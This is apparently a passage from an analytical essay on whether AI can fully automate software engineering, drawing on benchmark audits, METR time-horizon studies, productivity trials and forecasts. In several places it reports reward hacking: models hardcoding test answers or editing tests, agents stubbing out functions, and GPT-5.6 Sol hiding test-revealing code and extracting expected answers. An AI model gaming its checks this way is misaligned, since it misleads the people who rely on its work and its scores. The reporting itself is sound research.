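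In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the reported repairs from GenProg and two similar systems. Most of the repairs did not produce the right outputs on the tests, and had been accepted because of errors in the software that evaluated them. The overwhelming majority were incorrect and amounted to deleting part of what the program did. Suppose the clinic's system crashes when it sends a reminder to a patient who has no telephone number. Deleting the reminder feature stops the crash, and every test will pass unless one of them checks that reminders are sent.

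Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality from a program. It produced more correct repairs than any of the three earlier systems, and at least as many repairs that passed the tests. The earlier systems searched a much larger range of changes but gained nothing from it, because their score could not distinguish repairing functionality from removing it, a problem that a better search method would not have solved.

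Today's models probably write correct repairs much more often than GenProg, which had no information about what the code was for. But the agents that replaced Bun's functions with empty stand-ins did something similar to GenProg, and inexperienced human programmers also write code that does no more than pass the available tests.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In coding, a model might write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or it might change the tests. One of the evolutionary searches described earlier scored well on a scheduling task by scheduling only 3 of the 300 transactions.

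More searching makes it more likely that the chosen program exploits a gap in the tests. Suppose one attempt in a thousand does this and scores higher than any program that doesn't. A search that makes ten attempts and keeps the best has about a 1 percent chance of choosing an exploit. With 10,000 attempts, it is almost certain to choose one. The score therefore has to improve whenever the search does.

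Measured rates of reward hacking vary widely with the model and the task, and tend to be higher when the model can see or alter the code that scores it. These rates include only the cases that someone noticed.

### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard measure of coding agents. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the original repair, and has to write a change, or patch, that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI prepared this version in 2024 from a set of 1,699 problems. Three engineers independently reviewed each problem, and OpenAI removed the faulty ones.

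OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 problems. By that count, at least about 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 problems are seriously faulty. Epoch AI had been confident that only 5 to 10 percent were flawed.

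Many of the tests were too strict. One uses a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct patch that names the function differently fails. Other tests covered too much. The original programmer had sometimes fixed three problems at once, and the tests checked all three although only one was in the description.

A model can still pass such tests if it remembers the original patch. OpenAI found that all the leading models it examined could reproduce the original patch or the exact wording of some problems. For those problems, the score partly measures what was in the training text.

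OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If only 70 percent of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks probably had tests too weak to detect incomplete work, and the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests for others required.

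Most of the faults in SWE-bench Verified make models look less capable than they are, so the audits do not show that the models write bad software. They do show how hard it is to write a good check, even for limited problems with a known solution. Experts had already reviewed the problems in SWE-bench Verified. A test suite for a new booking system would have to cover far more behaviour, with no original patch to compare against.

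### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

Code can pass good tests and still not be what a project wants. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, nearly all of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved 68 percent of them.

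Even after adjusting for the reviewers' strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Some of these patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something elsewhere or did not solve the problem. The jobs were small, with the human patches changing about 17 lines on average.

METR does not present this as a fixed limit on the models' abilities. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study dates from autumn 2025. The study mainly shows that a test score measures only part of what maintainers care about.

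The 68 percent figure is another problem for the premise. Maintainers rejected nearly a third of the patches their own projects had already accepted, although they rated most of the human patches at least 80 percent of the way to acceptable. Standards may have changed since then, or reviewers may differ. Either way, an automatic score meant to match expert opinion would have no stable target.

### Better tests and formal proofs

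Developers can add a test after each failure. When new features kept breaking Carlini's compiler, he made the agents run the existing tests before they could add code. Tests can score any behaviour that someone can describe and a computer can reproduce. Keeping some of them secret makes it harder to write code just to pass the tests.

It is hard to write a test that rejects bad programs without also rejecting good ones. Suppose a test requires the clinic's system to display "Appointment cancelled". A program that displays "Your appointment is cancelled" will fail, although the receptionist would be equally happy with it. If the developer loosens the test to accept any message, a program that displays an error message will pass.

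A formal proof covers every possible input, not just the examples in a test suite. If a proof checker accepts a proof that the booking system never gives two patients the same slot, no sequence of bookings can make it do so. This closes the gaps between test cases, which reward hacking often exploits. But a program that refuses every booking also satisfies this rule. The specification therefore also needs a rule that a patient who asks for a free slot gets it, with an exception for slots that the doctor keeps for emergencies. Checking the proof does not show whether the list of rules is complete.

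Rust's compiler provides a limited proof of this kind. It guarantees that ordinary Rust code never uses memory after releasing it, but about 4 percent of Bun's new code is in sections where the guarantee does not apply. The assertion's disappearance from the released version did not break any memory rule, so the compiler accepted the code.

### Models as judges

Another model can judge qualities that are hard to test, such as whether the code is clear and follows a project's conventions. In the Bun port, the reviewing agents saw only the proposed change and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught several serious errors in code that compiled and looked reasonable. In one case, the new code freed memory that a library was still using.

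OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro compared this kind of judgement with that of experienced engineers. A review by agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks, while the engineers identified 249. They disagreed most about tests that checked too little. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, but the agents' review found it in 4.1 percent. If the engineers were right, the review missed more than half of the tests that would let incomplete work pass.

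A judge becomes less reliable when its scores are also the training reward, because training reinforces whatever it scores too highly. Sumner noticed his agents adding suspiciously long comments to explain their workarounds. If a judge gave higher scores to code with such comments, training would produce more of them. Developers can correct a judge by comparing its scores with those of human experts, but experts can disagree too, and METR's maintainers did not always agree with past decisions.

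### Rewards from real use

Learning on the job, which Erdil and colleagues hope for, could reveal needs that nobody wrote down. For example, a receptionist who cannot correct a mistake while the patient is at the desk will soon complain.

One clinic produces very little information. Suppose patients miss 5 percent of their appointments with the current version of the system and 4 percent with a new one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference with a standard statistical test, the clinic needs about 6,700 appointments with each version. At forty appointments a day, comparing two versions would take about 340 working days, and training usually needs thousands of attempts.

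A company that supplied a thousand similar clinics could make the same comparison in less than a day. But it would learn what suits clinics on average, which may differ from what suits this one, and patients would suffer from the bad versions. If the score were based on the number of missed appointments, a version could also improve its score by refusing patients who had missed one.

### Maintainability and unstated needs

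The four kinds of check differ most in how they deal with maintainability and with needs that nobody has stated.

| Check | Maintainability | Unstated needs |
|---|---|---|
| Better tests | Can measure how well an agent makes sample changes | Only after someone notices the need |
| Formal proofs | Can show that a change preserves the stated rules | None |
| Models as judges | Can assess clarity and structure | Can guess the common ones |
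| Real use | Shows the cost of changes, but over years | Can reveal them, but slowly and sometimes harmfully |

Maintainability is probably the easier of the two to score. A developer could give the finished program to a new agent, ask for ten changes, and count how many the agent makes without breaking anything. Carlini's compiler would presumably have scored badly by the end of the project. The main difficulty is choosing the changes, because the ones that ruin a program's structure are often ones nobody expected. The developer could take changes from the histories of real projects and keep them secret from the agent that writes the program. Such a test would be expensive, and it would measure how well the program accommodates typical changes, not the ones the clinic will need. Still, it would reward more of what Naur cared about than today's tests do.

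Unstated needs are harder to score, but developers could train a model to look for them. In a practice task, a simulated client could have twenty requirements, mention five and answer questions about the rest. The tests would cover all twenty, so the model would earn a reward only if it asked good questions, such as why the old timetable leaves ten minutes free after every fourth appointment. This would train the skill that Brooks thought most important. But someone still has to write the twenty requirements, and the simulated client can state a need as soon as the model asks about it. Real clients, as Brooks argued, often have to try a program before they can state what they need.

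Such training would help the clinic only if the skill carried over to real clients. The evidence on transfer is mixed. METR found that the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which the benchmark's tests do not measure. The share of patches that maintainers would accept also rose with the test scores, though perhaps more slowly. We do not know how much Anthropic trained its models directly for code quality, so these gains may not come from transfer. Greenblatt reports that the models' judgement is improving much more slowly than their general ability to work as agents, and that good judgement in one field does not carry over well to others.

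Premise 4 is therefore true of a large and valuable class of software, including ports, compilers and replacements for existing programs, but not of software in general. For the clinic's booking system, automatic checks can reject many bad programs but cannot yet identify which of the rest the clinic would want. An optimist can still expect a model to learn to make that choice if its training transfers well enough.

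## From most of the work to all of it

Machines might do nearly all of software engineering and still leave a part that needs engineers. The optimist's conclusion holds only if that part shrinks to nothing. In tests, AI agents can complete increasingly long tasks, which suggests that the part is shrinking fast. Studies of engineers who work with agents are more mixed, because checking the code takes up some of the time saved in writing it.

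### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. For most tasks, METR hires professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, h is at least 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the model's 80 percent horizon as 4 hours. If h is taken as 16 hours, the two horizons fit a curve with b = 1, which predicts success on 94 percent of one-hour tasks.

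| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR used a larger set of tasks and estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with 109 days on the old set. Most later estimates are around four months.

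The trend is more reliable than the individual values. METR's first set of tasks gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, well below the value in the table, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the values of recent models by up to 20 percent. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the results with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

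Some doublings can be harder than others even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

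The tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that they can be scored automatically, involve no other agents and rarely carry a penalty for mistakes. A model that cannot do tidy tasks is unlikely to manage untidy ones, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. But success on tidy tasks is much weaker evidence that a model can manage untidy ones. One of METR's tasks, described in Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph*, is to write a program that matches payments across time zones and currencies. It takes a person nearly 24 hours and comes with a 3,000-word specification, whereas the clinic has no such document for its booking system.

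METR acknowledges these limits. It compares its human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer, and it reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks, including one to design tests of AI models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, although progress on checkable tasks had continued.

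### GPT-5.6 Sol's three scores

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained three very different estimates of its time horizon from the same attempts. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. On one task, it hid code that revealed the secret tests in its intermediate submissions. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

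| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The range is so wide because few of METR's tasks are long enough to challenge the model. Suppose the four longest tasks each take a person 20 hours, and the model passes two honestly and two by cheating. If cheating counts as failure, the model has succeeded on half of them, so its horizon is near 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the model has passed all of them, and the tasks no longer show where its success rate falls to half. The estimate then comes from extending the curve far past the longest task.

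METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is sensible if the aim is to predict useful work. The clinic would gain nothing from a program that found the answers to its own tests. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it without cheating, so the rule may understate what the model can do. METR does not regard any of the three values as a robust measurement.

### What a 50 or 80 percent success rate leaves to people

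A model that succeeds half the time saves less than half the work, because someone has to check every attempt. Suppose an engineer could do a task in 4 hours, and checking the model's attempt takes 1 hour. If the engineer does the task by hand whenever the model fails, the expected time is 1 hour plus 4 hours multiplied by the failure rate.

| Model's success rate | Expected engineer time | Speed-up |
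|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 hours | 1.3 times |
| 80% | 1.8 hours | 2.2 times |
| 99% | 1.04 hours | 3.8 times |
| 100%, but still checked | 1 hour | 4 times |

Checking takes almost no effort when a good test suite exists, which is why agents could port Bun so quickly. Without one, checking limits how fast the work can go, and a more capable model cannot raise that limit unless people trust it enough to stop checking.

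It also matters whether failures are predictable. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An engineer who learned to recognise the tasks it always fails could do them without wasting time trying the model first. The mixed tasks are harder to manage, because the model may fail on a task it has completed before.

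METR does not report a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. On the curve for Claude Mythos Preview with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, the 99 percent horizon would be about 10 minutes. That estimate depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, but it suggests that a model with a long 50 percent horizon may still be far from doing work that nobody needs to check.

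### The limit on partial automation

By Brooks's arithmetic, machines that do 80 percent of a job instantly make the whole job at most five times faster. For machines that speed up a share s of the work by a factor of k, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

With s = 0.8 and k = 10, the speed-up is 3.6. If people also have to check the machine's part, and checking takes a quarter of the time they used to spend doing that part themselves, k is effectively 4 and the speed-up is 2.5.

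Pessimists can use this formula to explain why impressive demonstrations have modest effects on whole projects. But the formula also makes those modest effects weak evidence against eventual full automation. If machines did their share of the work instantly, raising that share from 50 to 60 percent would increase the overall speed-up only from 2 to 2.5 times. Going from 80 to 90 percent would double it, from 5 to 10 times, and 99 percent would give 100 times. Someone who judged progress by how fast projects finish would therefore see little for a long time and then a great deal, even if automation advanced at a constant pace.

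The shares also change as people respond to cheaper code. The clinic may ask for features it would never have paid for before, and each one brings decisions for people to make. Engineers may then be as busy as ever while producing much more software. The strict definition of full automation depends on whether any step still needs them, not on how many hours they work.

### Why a share of code is not a share of work

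Anthropic has said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. A figure like this can't be used directly as s in the formula. For example, building the booking system might take engineers 100 hours, 30 of them spent writing code. If a model instantly wrote 80 percent of the code, and every line would have taken the engineers equally long, it would save 24 hours and make the project 1.3 times faster.

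The saving could be smaller still. If engineers keep writing 100 lines a day while agents add 400, the agents' share is 80 percent, although no engineer writes any less. Some of the 400 lines may be valuable work that nobody would otherwise have done, and some may be code that a person would have written in 50 lines. The percentage is the same either way. It could also understate the change if agents design and test software as well as write code.

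Claims that coding is "solved" usually concern the 30 hours. TechRadar's *Anthropic hiring manager says he stopped giving coding interviews* quotes the manager, Felix Rieseberg, who dropped the tests because Claude now does better on them than the candidates. He still needs to hire people, and looks for taste, empathy and principled thinking in the prototypes they have built. Mastykarz (2026), in *"Coding is solved" misses the point*, gives an example from the other 70 hours. In a large organisation, he argues, a request to add a button raises questions whose answers are mostly not in the code, such as who owns that part of the system, which security rules apply and why nobody added the button before.

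Like Naur, Ewerlöf (2026) argues in *Coding is NOT solved* that understanding matters more than code. He adds that people cannot hand this understanding over to a machine if they are to remain responsible for the result. He makes exceptions for prototypes and personal software, whose code he thinks nobody needs to read. But if a machine could take over a program and answer for its faults as reliably as a good engineer, the clinic would have little reason to insist on a human.

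### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* notes that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also reported 3.1 workdays of agent activity for each human workday, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this does not mean 3.1 times as much research.

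An update in November gave success rates for agents working without intervention.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is rapid improvement on real tasks. A logistic curve drawn through the two figures for each month puts the 50 percent horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, so it doubled about every five months. The 80 percent horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. If these curves are right, agents became able to complete much longer tasks some of the time without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

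The 80 percent values need caution because they lie far from the two points on each curve. In its January 2026 discussion of the measure's limitations, METR warned that with this kind of curve, better results on hard tasks can lower the 80 percent horizon even if the model does no worse on easy ones. But Naam also gets 16 minutes from OpenAI's more detailed data, after raising OpenAI's own result to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. He finds that the 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. He gets nine minutes from similar data published by Google.

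Naam calculates that extending METR's trend overstates the length of real tasks by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. The gap exists partly because METR times people who are new to a project. An expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster, so a task that counts as ten hours for METR might count as one hour at OpenAI. The messiness of real work could explain the remaining factor of three or four.

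The kind of task made as much difference as its length. According to OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded on 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69 percent for communication and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. So even at a company that develops coding agents, the agents were better at several other kinds of work than at some software engineering. OpenAI measured all of this itself, although a company would not publish these figures purely to impress.

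### METR's study of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including results for models the company had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but found that AI mainly assisted researchers and seldom worked entirely alone.

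Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, the overall speed-up could be much smaller. If AI made people 12 times faster at about half of the work that holds up progress, and had no effect on the rest, overall progress would be 1.9 times as fast.

The evidence behind METR's conclusion is mostly secret. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. METR also acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the improvement.

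### METR's trials with developers

Self-reports are unreliable partly because people misjudge how much time AI saves them. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), although the developers believed it had made them faster.

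METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, according to Dubach's review of the evidence. Developers from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

These estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. For example, if AI halves the time for five of ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the others, the true saving is 25 percent. If the developer kept three of those five out of the trial, the measured saving would be only 14 percent. METR could not tell how large this effect was, and *We are Changing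 our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes the new data as an unreliable signal of AI's current effect.

In a survey METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Respondents also estimated that AI had already raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025, midway through METR's first trial, which measured a slowdown. That trial had different participants and measured speed rather than value. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

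### More code, and less human review

Studies find that much of the pressure has moved to the people who review code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set a target of doubling output with AI. AI came to write about 90 percent of their pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the program.

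| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Pull requests with a human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automatic review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were later 310. The number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The number that people did review also more than doubled, so the average reviewer had about twice as much to do.

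He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with the others, adjusting for author, month and size of change. The AI-written ones were just as likely to be merged, but after the company set its target they took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to approval. The increase in volume is harder to interpret, because it comes from comparing the same company at different times. A threefold rise in pull requests would mean much less if developers had started splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the AI-written ones were larger, with a median of 66 changed lines against 41 for the others.

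Human review has also become less common in open-source AI projects where people rely heavily on agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 code repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but below 30 percent of those from contributors who ran fleets of agents. The rate for this second group was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents existed, so part of the difference reflects who these contributors are.

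Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared coding activity with finished products. According to MIT Sloan's account, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, AI raised activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. The smaller rise in releases is roughly what the formula for partial automation predicts if writing code is a modest share of the work of producing a release. Downloads also depend on how much software people want, so they could have stayed flat even if the new releases were good.

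### Whether the studies are out of date

An optimist can reply that these studies describe models that developers have already replaced. This is clearly true of METR's early 2025 study, which found a slowdown. Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's view that developers were probably getting more help from AI by early 2026. Much of the second trial also took place before the improvement in coding agents that Karpathy noticed in December 2025.

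Predictions have lagged too. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software engineering forecasts for the whole of 2026 already seemed much too cautious the month after she made them. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic.

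The reply is weaker against the studies of review. Better models write more code, so reviewers have more to do unless people stop reviewing. The company that He and colleagues studied eventually let AI review and approve many changes by itself. Full automation would require this, so the important evidence is whether quality holds up when people review less.

In November 2026 Anthropic released tools that review code and approve routine changes. TechRadar's *Good news for AI coders* quotes the company's claim that the team behind Claude Code merged more than twice as many changes in September as in June, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40 percent. If output roughly doubled and the share undone fell by roughly 40 percent, the number of changes undone still rose by about a fifth. The team uses other checks besides Claude's review, and three months is too short to reveal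 the slow decay that Naur described. The result is still encouraging for optimists, because doubling output with worse review should have raised the share of bad changes.

OpenAI's October data are harder to dismiss as outdated, because the company has early access to its own best models. Agents there still failed to complete more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks alone. But their success rate doubled in seven months, so the data don't suggest that progress has stopped.

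### Forecasts of full automation

Forecasts of when AI will do everything differ by more than twenty years, partly because they concern different achievements.

| Source | What AI must do | Basis | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Fully automate AI research and development | Time horizons and recent signs of acceleration | More likely than not in 2027 |
| Zvi | The same | Similar evidence, with more allowance for delay | Under 50% in 2027 |
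| OpenAI | Work as an automated AI researcher | A company target | March 2028 |
| Newman | Lead projects of 100 person-years | Time horizons | Early 2030s to late 2030s |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Judgement of expert panels | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its forecast after METR's study of Anthropic. He gives a lower estimate of his own. Zvi and the Project both accept that a deliberate slowdown could delay the result. Automating AI research would cover a lot of difficult software engineering, but the researchers would be their own clients and could score much of the work by running it, so success there might not extend to the clinic's software.

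The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is too demanding to show when software engineering alone will be automated, because AI would also have to surpass excellent lawyers, accountants and teachers to meet it. The forecast dates are medians that assume such AI arrives before 2100, so they leave out the possibility that it never does. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress.

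Naam gives no date, but he objects to the trend that the faster forecasts extend. The original *AI 2027* scenario had models completing months-long tasks by now on a scale like METR's, and he calculates that this overstates the length of real tasks they can complete by more than a hundred times. A factor of a hundred is about seven doublings, so it would delay the forecast by a little over two years if real tasks followed the same trend. His more serious objection is that, at 80 percent success, real tasks have not followed that trend.

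The booking system shows how much depends on that choice. If it would take one engineer a year, or 2,000 hours, a model with a 16-hour horizon in March 2026 needs seven more doublings. That would take until mid-2028 at four months per doubling, or spring 2030 at seven. The model would then succeed half the time, on a project with a complete specification and an automatic grader. To succeed four times out of five, a model would need about 13 doublings from the 16 minutes that Naam found at OpenAI in October 2026. That would take until early 2031 at four months per doubling. The rough curves from OpenAI's data show the 80 percent horizon rising by only about a quarter in seven months, and at that pace it would take more than twenty years.
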